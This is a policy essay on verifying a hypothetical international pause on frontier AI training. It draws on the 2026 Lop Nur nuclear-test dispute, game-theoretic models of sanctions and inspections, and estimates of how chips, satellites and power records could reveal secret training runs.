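France and Germany opposed the invasion of Iraq even though their intelligence services also suspected that it had kept some banned weapons. The allies disagreed less about the facts than about what level of suspicion could justify a war.

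### The tremor at Lop Nur

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, accused China of holding secret nuclear tests, including one on 22 June 2020, and of preparing tests with yields of hundreds of tons. This was the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating its obligations under the test ban treaty, according to Liang's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (2026). A former senior official told CNN, in a report carried by KRDO, that the government had declassified information about the 2020 test.

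On 17 February, DiNanno's colleague Christopher Yeaw added that a station in Kazakhstan, about 720 kilometres from China's Lop Nur test site, had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75. He saw "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion", according to *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (Brumfiel, 2026). *A Nuclear Test in China, Maybe* (Dengler, 2026) puts the magnitudes of China's known tests at Lop Nur in the 1990s between 4.9 and 6.5. Even the smallest of those would have produced seismic waves more than 100 times as high as those from the event Yeaw described.

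The CTBTO, which runs the test ban treaty's monitoring network, issued two statements about the same morning. On 6 February it said that its stations had detected no event "consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion" (CTBTO, 2026). On 17 February it said that they had detected two very small events, 12 seconds apart (CTBTO, 2026). The network can reliably identify explosions of about 500 tonnes or more. These events were far below that level, so the CTBTO could not determine their cause with confidence.

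China had already used the first statement in its defence. On 11 February its ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, said it "fully demonstrates" that the accusation was groundless (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *China's Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna*, 2026). Li was treating a failure to identify an explosion as proof that none took place. Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, finds the change between the two statements hard to explain, but they are compatible because a tremor can be too small to show the characteristics of a test.

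Independent seismologists were also cautious. Liang reports that NORSAR, the Norwegian observatory, found P waves that were strong relative to the S waves, as an explosion would produce. But earthquakes can sometimes look like this too, especially when only one good station has recorded them. NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the allegation, and it could not locate the event precisely. According to Osugi, the CTBTO's coordinates are well over 100 kilometres from the test site.

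DiNanno said China had hidden the explosion by decoupling, which means setting off a device in a large underground cavity so that less of its energy reaches the rock as seismic waves. Osugi gives NORSAR's estimate of the yield as 3 to 15 tonnes if the event was an ordinary underground explosion. A 2012 National Academies report, which Liang cites, gives the greatest recorded reduction in seismic signal as a factor of 70, in salt, and the expected reduction in harder rock as a factor of 20 to 40. China's known underground tests at Lop Nur were in granite and other rock, so a decoupled explosion there might have had a true yield of 60 to 600 tonnes. That range fits the American account, but it depends on assuming that there was an explosion and a suitable cavity.

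Decoupling makes such disputes hard to settle because an accuser can always attribute a weak signal to it. Daley writes that opponents of a test ban once stressed the assumptions most favourable to a cheat, while supporters stressed how difficult the method would be in practice.

Other evidence has done little to settle the dispute. In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, Rodgers and Bermudez compared images of one tunnel area taken in March 2020 and three days after the alleged test, and saw no significant change. They note that China could have used another part of the site or left no visible sign. Nobody has announced finding radioactive traces. Yeaw declined to say whether the United States had intelligence beyond the seismic data, and no other government had confirmed the claim, according to PISM (2026), a Polish research institute.

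Governments might also disagree about whether a very small release of nuclear energy counts as a test. Liang says the treaty's negotiators all understood it to forbid any self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction, but Rodgers and Bermudez say the treaty contains no agreed definition. They also suggest that China might have produced a nuclear yield by accident during a safety experiment, as the United States did in the 1950s.

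An on-site inspection soon after the event might have helped, but the treaty allows inspections only once it is in force, and nine more countries must ratify it before then. China and the United States are among the nine, so each has helped to keep the dispute unresolved. Even if the treaty were in force, it would leave the final judgement to its members, as Osugi notes.

The United States had its own reasons to make the accusation. In October 2025 President Donald Trump had announced that the United States would resume nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, and DiNanno mentioned this just before accusing China. Trump had also said in a television interview that "China does test, and we're gonna test also", according to TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges*. Yeaw said the United States would not "remain at an intolerable disadvantage",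 Jewish World Review reported. China called the accusation a pretext.

The State Department had raised concerns about Lop Nur since 2019, before Trump's announcement, but its evidence was already in dispute. FAS's *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticised one of the department's annual reports for offering little evidence. The department also seemed to retreat from some earlier claims about secret Russian tests, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Makes Noncompliance Charges*.

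Matching China would be a bad choice for the United States in any case, because Chinese scientists would probably learn more from each new test. The United States has held more than a thousand nuclear tests, and China only 45. As far as is publicly known, the United States has not carried out Trump's threat. On 30 September 2026 it set off chemical explosives underground to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests (The Straits Times, *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear*, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) connects the experiment to the allegation against China.

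In September the Wall Street Journal revealed confidential discussions between the United States and China about China's arsenal and its compliance with the test ban, according to Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026). Williams (2026), summarizing the Journal's report in *Trump-Xi Jinping, the nuclear dossier emerges*, writes that American officials used meetings in Geneva, New York and Casablanca to ask China about the alleged tests.

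In October CNN reported that the US and China had discussed visits to each other's nuclear laboratories, and that China had raised the idea first, according to CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026). They had also discussed visits to test sites, but only informally, according to 观察者网's *美媒：中美正讨论互访核设施可能性* (2026), which added that Reuters could not verify the report. Visits would probably reveal little about a tiny explosion in 2020, but they might make a future accusation easier to check.

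### When doubt led to force

In these cases, governments often held back as the evidence improved and acted more firmly as it weakened, so the strength of the evidence did not decide their response.

| Case | Change in the evidence | Change in the response |
|---|---|---|
| Vela, 1979–80 | Underwater recordings supported a test | The White House panel favoured a meteoroid |
| Soviet germ weapons, 1980–90 | A senior insider described the programme | Public accusation gave way to private pressure |
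| Iraq, November 2002 to March 2003 | Inspectors found no stockpiles | Inspections gave way to invasion |
| Lop Nur, February to October 2026 | Little new public evidence | Public accusation gave way to quiet talks |

The accuser's interests explain this pattern better. This explanation risks being circular, because a motive is easy to find after a decision, but several of these interests were on record before the disputed evidence appeared. Carter had put great effort into Israel's peace with Egypt before the satellite detected the flash. Congress had made removing Saddam Hussein official American policy in 1998, and Trump had ordered new tests before DiNanno accused China.

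Interests alone do not explain why doubt led to war only in Iraq. The United States already wanted to act there, but it also expected a war to do it little harm. Reagan was hostile to the Soviet Union and glad to publicise its violations, but he could not attack a nuclear superpower over an anthrax outbreak. In October 2002, while preparing for war with Iraq, the United States also confronted North Korea over a secret enrichment programme. North Korea expelled inspectors and left the NPT within months, yet the United States chose diplomacy. North Korean artillery could hit Seoul, whereas American officials expected to defeat Iraq quickly.

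Good evidence can still show that an accusation is wrong. In August 1997 US officials suspected Russia of a small nuclear test at Novaya Zemlya, its Arctic test site. Seismologists used recordings from several stations to place the tremor under the Kara Sea, about 130 kilometres from the site, and by November the US government had accepted that it was not a nuclear test. The 2020 tremor was harder to locate because only one good station recorded it.

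Evidence also affects which governments join in. Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 was indisputable, and the Security Council authorised force. In 2003, when the evidence that Iraq had banned weapons was disputed, the United States and Britain went to war without the Council's approval and with far fewer partners. A powerful enough government can act on disputed evidence, but it will struggle to persuade others to contribute.

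Interests seem to have mattered more than evidence in these four cases, chiefly because the evidence was unclear enough for governments to act on their interests. Carter could avoid punishing anyone because the flash was ambiguous, but Clinton had to punish India after it announced its tests. Under an AI pause, a government that already wanted to resume training could also take advantage of doubt, by citing a rival's suspected training run without having to prove it happened.

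### Violations that nobody found

All these disputes began because somebody noticed something. The record would omit any secret programme that no accident, defector or telltale signal exposed, along with most suspicions that officials quietly dropped. Four known programmes would suggest only one hidden programme if outsiders discovered four in every five, but sixteen if they discovered one in five. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth.

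The known cases give some reason to suspect that the detection rate is low. Inspectors discovered the full extent of Iraq's early nuclear programme only because Iraq had lost the war over Kuwait. Horschig (2025), in *Fragile Consensus*, writes that the test ban's monitoring system makes secret testing "almost impossible", which is fair for explosions of a kiloton or more but too strong for very small ones. No comparable monitoring system has existed for germ weapons or AI training runs.

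## What formal models say about punishing and matching under uncertainty

A government that receives an alarm about a secret training run has to judge how likely the run is, and whether responding to a false alarm or ignoring a real run would harm it more. The example below combines these two judgements, using illustrative numbers because nobody has measured the real ones for AI.

Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that a particular state defects by breaking a cap on AI training. Monitors raise an alarm for 60% of defections and a false alarm in 5% of the years when the state complies. Over 1,000 such years, 100 defections would produce 60 true alarms, and the other 900 years would produce 45 false ones. So 60 of the 105 alarms would be correct, and an alarm raises the chance of a defection from 10% to 57%. If a year passes without an alarm, the chance falls to about 4.5%.

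Instruments detect full-sized nuclear tests much more reliably. If they caught 99% of tests and gave a false alarm in only 0.01% of other years, an alarm would raise the same 10% chance to 99.9%. Most of that improvement comes from the low false-alarm rate. An AI monitor that caught 99% of defections but still gave false alarms in 5% of other years would raise the chance only to 69%.

### When an alarm is good enough

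Let p be the chance that the state has defected. Let C be the cost of acting against a state that has in fact complied, and L the cost of failing to act against one that has defected. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, and holding back has an expected cost of p × L. A government should therefore act if p × L is the larger, which means that

p > C / (C + L)

Suppose that sanctioning an innocent state would do 3 units of harm, through lost trade and a damaged relationship, and that failing to sanction a guilty one would do 1. Sanctions are then justified only if the chance of guilt is above 75%. If needless training does 1 unit of harm and falling behind a secret rival does 4, matching is justified once that chance is above 20%. An alarm that raises the chance of guilt to 57% would justify matching but not sanctions.

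The next table keeps both bars where they are and changes one other thing at a time.

| Change to the example | Chance of defection after the alarm | Sanctions? | Matching? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | No | Yes |
| Initial suspicion of 1%, not 10% | 11% | No | No |
| Initial suspicion of 25% | 80% | Yes | Yes |
| False alarms in 2% of years, not 5% | 77% | Yes | Yes |
| False alarms in 30% of years | 18% | No | No |
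| A second, independent alarm | 94% | Yes | Yes |

With the original monitor, an alarm leads to matching without sanctions whenever the initial suspicion is between about 2% and 20%. A very suspicious government would match even without an alarm. If its suspicion started at 40%, a year with no alarm would lower it to 22%, which is still above the threshold for matching.

Different values of C and L can reverse the result. If the sanctions were a ban on chip exports that a government could easily lift, C and L might both be 1, and the bar would fall to 50%. The loss from needless matching might also far exceed the cost of the training itself, because matching could end the pause for everyone. For a government that valued the pause at 8, C would rise from 1 to 9 and the bar for matching would rise to 69%. The same 57% alarm would then justify sanctions but not matching. But much of the damage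 from a broken pause would fall on other countries, so a government that counted only its own losses would match too readily.

The rule also assumes that a government estimates p honestly before it decides. American presidents who needed Pakistan's help seem to have decided first and then fitted their estimate to the decision when they certified that the country had no bomb.

### Three governments and three alarms

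Sanctions often need several governments. Suppose three governments must each see their own alarm before they act, and each has an independent 60% chance of seeing one after a real defection. All three will see one only 22% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). A looser rule would bring more false alarms.

| Alarms needed to act | Real defections that lead to action | Innocent years that lead to action | Chance that the action is justified |
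|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 22% | 0.01% | 99.5% |
| Any two | 65% | 0.7% | 91% |
| Any one | 94% | 14% | 42% |

Requiring alarms from any two governments looks best here, since it catches slightly more than one government would alone and makes far fewer mistakes. But the governments would have to share what they had seen and believe each other. If they kept their alarms private, a government that had just seen one would think there was only a 21% chance that both of the others had seen one too.

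The figures also depend on the alarms being independent. If three intelligence services rely on the same informant, as several did with the Iraqi defector Curveball, three alarms provide little more evidence than one.

### Punishing a state that kept its promise

The rule so far treats each alarm as a separate event. Over many years, how governments respond to alarms also affects whether anyone is tempted to cheat, so it can be rational to punish a state that is almost certainly innocent. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, worked this out for cartels, groups of firms that agree to produce less to keep prices high.

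In their model, each firm sees the market price but not how much the other firms produce. A low price may mean that a firm has secretly overproduced, or only that customers are buying less. The firms agree to restrict output and set a trigger price. Whenever the market price falls below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed time, then restrict output again. A firm that overproduces earns more today but makes a return to competition more likely. The arrangement holds if, for every firm, the expected loss from that added risk cancels the gain.

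No firm then has a reason to cheat, so none does. The price still sometimes falls below the trigger because demand is weak, and the firms fight a price war even though each knows the others have complied. If they ignored the low price, overproducing would carry no risk and the cartel would collapse. Green and Porter describe a hypothetical industry with figures close to those estimated for an American railway cartel of the 1880s. The price has a 2.5% chance of falling below the trigger in any normal week, which leads to about one ten-week price war a year. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1986), in *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring*, later showed that the best symmetric schemes in this model can be just as simple, with only two levels of production.

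An AI pause on the same principle would let its members resume training for a set time after an alarm. If monitors reported once a year on a single state and gave false alarms 5% of the time, a pause that everyone honoured would still have a 40% chance of at least one interruption within ten years. A government that applied the earlier rule to each alarm would find such an interruption absurd, because the rule forbids action against a state known to be innocent. Green and Porter's answer is that deterrence requires someone to bear a loss, which in their cartel falls on every member.

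That answer depends partly on the firms being unable to punish one suspect without punishing everyone, since they choose only how much to produce. Governments can direct sanctions at a single state, so a mistake should do less harm to the others.

Other differences make an AI pause harder to run than a cartel. Green and Porter assume that all the firms see the same price and so always know whether a price war is on. Governments with private evidence might disagree about whether the pause was still in force, and some would resume training while others kept to it. The model also describes a stable industry, whereas better algorithms would make cheating more tempting each year. The greatest difference is that firms can go back to where they were after a price war, whereas ten weeks of unrestricted training would leave behind new models that few governments would delete.

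### Matching without an alarm

A pause could also break down before any monitor reports anything. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, consider two players who must decide at the same time whether to acquire new weapons. There is a small chance that a player would arm whatever the other does. Otherwise, he would prefer that neither side arms, but would arm if he expected the other to.

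That small chance can grow as each side thinks about the other. Suppose 10% of possible rivals would train a forbidden model in any case, and a further 15% are nervous enough to match at a 10% suspicion. A government that does not know which kind of rival it faces should put the chance of forbidden training at 25%. That is above the 20% threshold in the earlier example, so even a fairly relaxed government would resume training.

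More information can make an AI race more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. A team can improve its chances of winning by skimping on safety, and the winner's carelessness may cause a disaster. The danger increases with the number of teams, the enmity between them and, to the researchers' surprise, how much they know about each other.

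A two-team version shows how this can happen. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and 2, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (certain disaster if it wins) and 1 (no risk). The team with the higher value of skill minus safety wins. Each team considers a victory for the other as bad as a disaster.

If neither team knows its own skill or its rival's, neither gains by cutting corners as long as the other takes full precautions. Luck mostly decides the race, so slightly less safety gives too small an advantage to justify the risk. If both skill levels are public, the weaker team knows how reckless it must be to win, and the stronger team can stay ahead only if its safety level is no higher than its lead in skill. With a lead of 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. Averaged over all possible leads, the risk is about 42%, compared with zero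 when neither team knows either skill level.

Later work by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager found that information can reduce the danger as well as increase it, because rivals have more reason to cut corners when they learn that they are close and less when they learn that they are far apart.

These race models describe teams that are already competing, and the information in them is about ability. Under a pause, governments would mainly want to know whether a rival had complied, and evidence that it had should calm them. The models' warning applies better after an alarm. If the evidence also showed that the suspect had nearly caught up, the leading country might resume its own training in a hurry and with less care.

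### Keeping rivals guessing

A holdout may also want others to be unsure what it has. Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, analyse a big power that is considering attacking a small one. The small power may have secretly invested in advanced weapons, and it can admit or refuse inspectors. The model assumes that inspectors never make mistakes.

Neither side knows what kind of opponent it faces. The big power may be a dove, which does not want to attack; a hawk, which would attack even an armed opponent; or an opportunist, which would attack only an unarmed one. The small power is probably normal but may be "crazy", which in this model means it is more likely to do something like share its weapons with terrorists.

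If inspections always reveal the truth, an unarmed country has no protection from an opportunist, so the small power always tries to arm. If it can refuse inspections, doubt about whether it is armed gives it some of the protection that weapons would. Suppose a weapons programme costs 1, succeeds half the time, and would reduce the damage from an attack by 5. Secret weapons help only if an attack comes, so the programme is worth its cost only if the chance of an attack is above 40% (1 ÷ (0.5 × 5)). A small power that expects a lower chance of attack can save the money and rely on others' doubt.

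Whether the big power gains from this depends on how much the weapons cost:

- If they are so expensive that the small power would not build them even under inspection, the big power gains nothing from ambiguity.
- If they are somewhat cheaper, every kind of big power is better off with ambiguity, because it makes arming less likely.
- If they are cheap, the small power will probably arm anyway, and at least some opportunists would rather know.

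Ambiguity can also lead an opportunist to attack a country that turns out to be armed. Talk does not always help. In one version of the model, some opportunists demand inspections while doves and hawks both send friendly messages, so the small power cannot tell a dove from a hawk that hopes to find it unarmed.

Saddam Hussein is Baliga and Sjöström's main example of a ruler who used doubt to deter an attack. But Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, cite research by Gregory Koblentz, who found ample evidence against the common view that Saddam kept doubt alive to deter Iran, and none for it. The general point does not depend on Iraq. In the models of *Strategic Uncertainty As a Cause of War*, states that start with no secrets still choose to keep each other guessing about their strength, even though this can lead to war. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with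 multiple adversaries* models a country with two adversaries, one tempted to attack it if it is weak and the other to strike before it grows strong. The case for ambiguity then depends partly on how accurate the adversaries' intelligence is.

Deliberate ambiguity would probably do less to prevent a secret training run than to prevent a weapons program. Baliga and Sjöström assume that weapons bring a normal small power no benefit in peacetime. A secret AI model would be useful every day, so a holdout would have reason to train one even if others' doubt about whether it had one already protected it from attack.

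The big power in their model can also only attack or do nothing, and it already has advanced weapons. During an AI pause, a worried rival could instead resume its own training. Doubt might then discourage an attack and encourage matching, and a holdout that was only bluffing could end the pause without training anything.

### When enforcers hide what they know

A government with good evidence of a defection has to decide whether to publish it. The usual view is that publicity strengthens rules, because it shames the offender and helps others organise a punishment. In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, Carnegie and Carson (2018) generalise from their explanation of American silence about Israel to argue that publicity can also weaken rules. Other countries may feel directly threatened and break the rule to protect themselves. Even those in no danger may conclude that violations are common and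 that another would do little harm to their reputation.

Their model has three countries. The first has broken the rule. The second, the enforcer, knows this and can either reveal it or cover it up. The third knows only what the enforcer reveals, and may break the rule too. The enforcer should reveal the violation if publicity would make the offender back down. It should also reveal it if the third country would obey the rule anyway, partly because cover-ups are embarrassing when they come out. The enforcer does better to hide the violation only when the offender will not back down and the third country is likely to follow the offender's example.

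Carnegie and Carson compared this prediction with American policy towards 13 nuclear programmes. The United States hid what it knew about five of them, in Israel, India, South Africa, Pakistan and, before 1990, Iraq. In each case, American officials expected the country to continue and feared that others would copy it. The United States did not hide what it knew about Brazil's programme. Officials also expected Brazil to resist pressure, but its main rival, Argentina, did not seem likely to build a bomb in response.

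All 13 cases fit the prediction, which is impressive but a little too neat. Carnegie and Carson had to judge from government documents what officials believed, and the officials may have adjusted their beliefs to suit a decision they had already made. Carnegie and Carson accept that Pakistan's case has more than one sufficient explanation, as the war in Afghanistan suggests. NIPP (2026), a paper from an American think tank sceptical of arms control, offers a less flattering explanation for such silence, arguing that Washington is reluctant to call out violations, or to act on them seriously, because it wants to protect the arms control process itself. Only Carnegie and Carson's explanation also predicts when the silence will end.

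In the model, the enforcer wants to preserve the rule, would rather see one violation than two, and can prove what it says. Under an AI pause, the United States and China would probably be the countries best placed to detect a violation. They would also be the most likely to match one, and either might want the pause to collapse. Even a government that wanted to keep the pause might fail to hide a violation, since a company or an independent researcher could reveal it.

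Secrecy also does some harm even when it works, because once other countries suspect that enforcers hide violations, they can no longer take silence as a sign of full compliance.

### The price of letting inspectors in

Inspections could give governments evidence that they all accept, yet rivals have seldom agreed to them. Coe and Vaynman's model explains why. One state may secretly arm, and the other may respond with an attack, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. They can avoid all this with a deal in which the first state promises not to arm and the second rewards it for its restraint. Leaving out the discount for future payoffs, such a deal can survive if

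[λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt. S is the largest reward the other side can offer, G is the gain from arming successfully, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is what a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

Suppose λ is 20%, S is 1, G is 4 and k is 0.1. Cheating then has an expected gain of 0.7. With the 60% monitor from the earlier example, its expected loss is 0.68, so cheating is slightly better than complying. The other side would need to detect at least 62.5% of attempts to prevent it. A faster route to the weapon or a larger prize would raise that figure.

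The first λ on the left reflects Coe and Vaynman's assumption that a successful attempt immediately becomes common knowledge. They reason that a newly armed state wants others to know its strength so that it can demand more from them. This fits a country that tests a bomb, but a state that kept its new AI model secret would lose its reward only if monitors caught it. The required detection rate in the example would then rise from 62.5% to roughly 70%.

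Coe and Vaynman also leave out false alarms. They say a modest number would not change their results much, but that a deal becomes harder to sustain as false alarms become more common, because a state that complies may suffer anyway. Their model treats sanctions and matching as equivalent, which is a more serious limit for choosing between them. It can show whether a violation would bring a damaging response, but not which one.

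If inspections revealed only whether a state had complied, a deal would always be possible, even with imperfect inspections and however tempting it was to cheat. In practice, more openness makes cheating easier to detect but can also show the other side where to strike or how weak its rival is. No deal is possible when an inspection thorough enough to reassure one government would be too dangerous for the other. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that their main results still hold when both sides can arm.

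They find this problem in several periods. Britain resisted inspections between the world wars partly because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low and the Admiralty did not want other countries to find out. In the early 1980s the United States proposed letting American and Soviet inspectors visit any missile site at any time, then decided it could not accept this itself. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed only more limited inspections. Among other measures, inspectors at one factory used a sensor to check whether departing missiles were of the banned type without revealing how the permitted missiles worked.

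An AI data centre might hold a company's most valuable trade secrets and a government's military software on the same machines. Inspectors would need something like that missile sensor, able to measure a training run without exposing the model or the data.

### Technologies that are hard to limit

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, use the same trade-off to explain why some technologies are easier to limit than others. They consider how easily an observer can tell a technology's military form from its civilian one, and how widely armed forces and businesses use it. Inspectors need to see more when the two forms look alike, and if the technology is widely used, they are likely to learn more than the inspected country wants them to know.

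| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian forms easy to tell apart** | Intercontinental missiles since about 1970: few obstacles to a deal | Warships: deals that avoid or restrict inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: deals with intrusive inspections | Anti-satellite weapons since the 1970s: almost no deals |

Vaynman and Volpe tested this on 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry them. Nuclear technology is hard to classify by sight because the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. But it has few uses, so inspectors who visit a reactor learn little about the rest of a country's forces. That helps explain why so many countries accepted NPT safeguards. Attempts to ban anti-satellite weapons failed repeatedly from 1978 on. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also destroy it,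 and the Soviet Union wanted the ban to cover the American space shuttle. By then satellites also served so many military and commercial purposes that the Reagan administration thought inspections would reveal too much.

Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for technologies that have many uses and whose military and civilian forms look alike, and they expect AI to fall into it. Military and civilian AI systems would differ mainly in their code, which governments would not want to show to a rival. They suggest that states might do better to restrict how others use AI than what AI they possess. They acknowledge that, under such restrictions, governments could respond only after the damage was done.

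Their pessimism about AI is an extrapolation, because their study excluded technologies that only improve other weapons, and they expect armed forces to use much of AI that way. They were also writing about limits on military AI, whereas a cap on compute would apply to every large training run. Inspectors would have to measure the size of a run, which is difficult in a different way, but they would not have to decide whether the model was military or civilian.

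Coe and Vaynman consider a similar shortcut for the period between the world wars, when countries could have banned all mechanised vehicles instead of only military ones. This would have been easier to check, but it might have damaged the civilian economy more than any government would accept. A cap on AI training would do the same kind of harm, because it would also stop large runs meant for medicine or business. It would not remove the risk of espionage either, since inspectors would still have to visit data centres that hold other people's secrets.

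## Which traces a secret frontier training run would leave

The monitor in the earlier examples caught 60% of defections. Nobody knows the real detection rate for AI, because no cap on training runs exists and so nobody has had to look for a violation. But several technical studies estimate what outsiders could observe. Some evidence shows that a state has enough chips for a forbidden run (capacity), and some shows that the chips are in use (activity). Evidence of a finished model and what it can do (a result) is much rarer.

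Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide monitoring into three tasks: watching the chips that governments know about, tracking new chips as factories make them, and finding hidden chips. They think the first two are technically manageable. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, as developers need less and less computing power to build a dangerous model.

### How long a forbidden run takes

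A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips draws about 130 megawatts. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, estimate about 70 megawatts for the chips alone and 150 including servers and networking. Scaling up the figure for a smaller cluster in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives 120 megawatts.

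At 40% of peak speed, those chips perform 4 × 10^19 FLOP a second. They would pass 10^24 FLOP, the cap Scher and colleagues later proposed, in about 7 hours, and 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 290 days | 79 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 290 days |
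| 100,000 | 130 MW | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 1,475,000 | 1,250 MW | 28 minutes | 2 days |

The last row is Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest site that the research group Epoch AI has mapped. In August 2024 the largest known site had 80,000 H100-equivalents, by Epoch AI's count, and would have needed almost 9 hours to pass 10^24 operations. The capacity of the largest known site has since doubled about every seven months.

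A company with 100,000 chips could exceed the cap overnight and spend the rest of the year on permitted work, so a government that knows about a large site still knows very little about whether a forbidden run took place there.

The table also shows that with a low cap, monitors would have to worry about far more buildings. A site would need roughly 10,000 chips or more to break a limit of 10^26 within a year, but only about a hundred to break a limit of 10^24.

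### Tracking chips from the factory

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for data centres. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, and a handful of companies control the neighbouring steps in the supply chain. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, three firms make the fast memory, and Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors. If these companies cooperated, monitors could follow each new chip to a registered data centre, much as safeguards inspectors follow uranium, and learn about computing capacity before anyone could train a model with it.

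Millions of chips are already in use, however, and no government kept track of them all. Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the company that owned them. In the same data, 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million are in China and 3.36 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper limit on the largest cluster anyone could be hiding.

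A million is a high limit, enough for ten clusters of 100,000. The totals are also uncertain. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* notes that they rest on company accounts and analysts' estimates, because chipmakers often do not disclose exact sales, and that smuggling makes the chips even harder to trace. A cluster of 10,000 chips could break the cap in three days, but it is only 0.05% of the world's stock, and a first stocktake is very unlikely to be that accurate.

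Chips could also help report their own location. A chip would answer signals from servers in known places, and its reply time would limit how far it could be from each server. Scher and Thiergart doubt that present chips are secure enough to stop a determined government from faking the answers, and they expect more secure chips to take at least two years to develop.

### What satellites show

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers find data centres with public evidence. They start with news reports, company announcements and planning documents, then buy satellite photographs. An AI data centre usually has large cooling units on or beside it, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation nearby. The researchers count the cooling units and measure their fans to estimate how much heat the site can remove. They work out the site's power from that estimate, then use the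 power and the owner's likely purchases to estimate how many chips are inside.

Koopmanschap and Barten reported in July 2026 that Epoch AI had located sites holding 15% of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives roughly the same share for the database's launch in November 2025, when it covered 13 American sites. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* records 86 sites and an estimated 44% of global AI compute by mid-September 2026. On 3 December, Epoch AI put the share at 46%, with a 90% chance that the true figure lay between 30% and 79%. The 15% figure evidently reflected how far the researchers had got in their search, rather than the limits of what satellites can find.

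Still, Epoch AI has mostly mapped sites that nobody was trying to hide. Most are in the United States, where local governments publish permits and companies like to publicize their sites. Epoch says it probably misses many sites below 100 megawatts. Standard Amazon buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious cooling fans outside. Epoch once calculated an impossible 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin because it mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another. It expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time, which is accurate enough to rank sites but not to decide whether one slightly exceeded a limit.

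Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia shows what researchers can learn from images of a site in China. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, workers began clearing the land on 8 October 2023, after an official ceremony. The first building was running by 11 June 2025, judging from a photograph in which it looked complete and some of the cooling fans had left coloured smears, a sign that they were turning. Later images showed water vapour above the towers and cars parked outside another building. By August 2026 the site had an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of power for its computing equipment.

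So outsiders had about 20 months' notice of the first building and could date its opening fairly well. They had evidence of its capacity, and later that it was operating, but not of what its chips were computing. Epoch AI adds that it often cannot tell who uses a site, because AI companies rent computing from other firms under secret contracts.

### Below ten megawatts

Satellites are good at detecting data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. They base this mainly on an experiment by Joshua Clymer, who built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every data centre above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. The test was small and run by one researcher, and intelligence agencies may do better, but there is a physical reason to expect smaller sites to be harder to find.

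A site with 10,000 chips needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. These look odd on a building that may cover only 2,000 square metres, because only about 3% of small and medium-sized American commercial buildings have a cooling tower. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. Aircraft can take sharper pictures than satellites, but the pictures show only the outside of the building, and the suspected state can keep aircraft out of its airspace.

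Electricity records can show activity while it is happening. A data centre uses a steady amount of power day and night, whereas most offices and shops use much less after closing. But cold stores, smelters and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 5,000 H100s use about as much power as 5,500 American homes. Monitors would also need the power company's help, and its records would not cover a site with its own generators.

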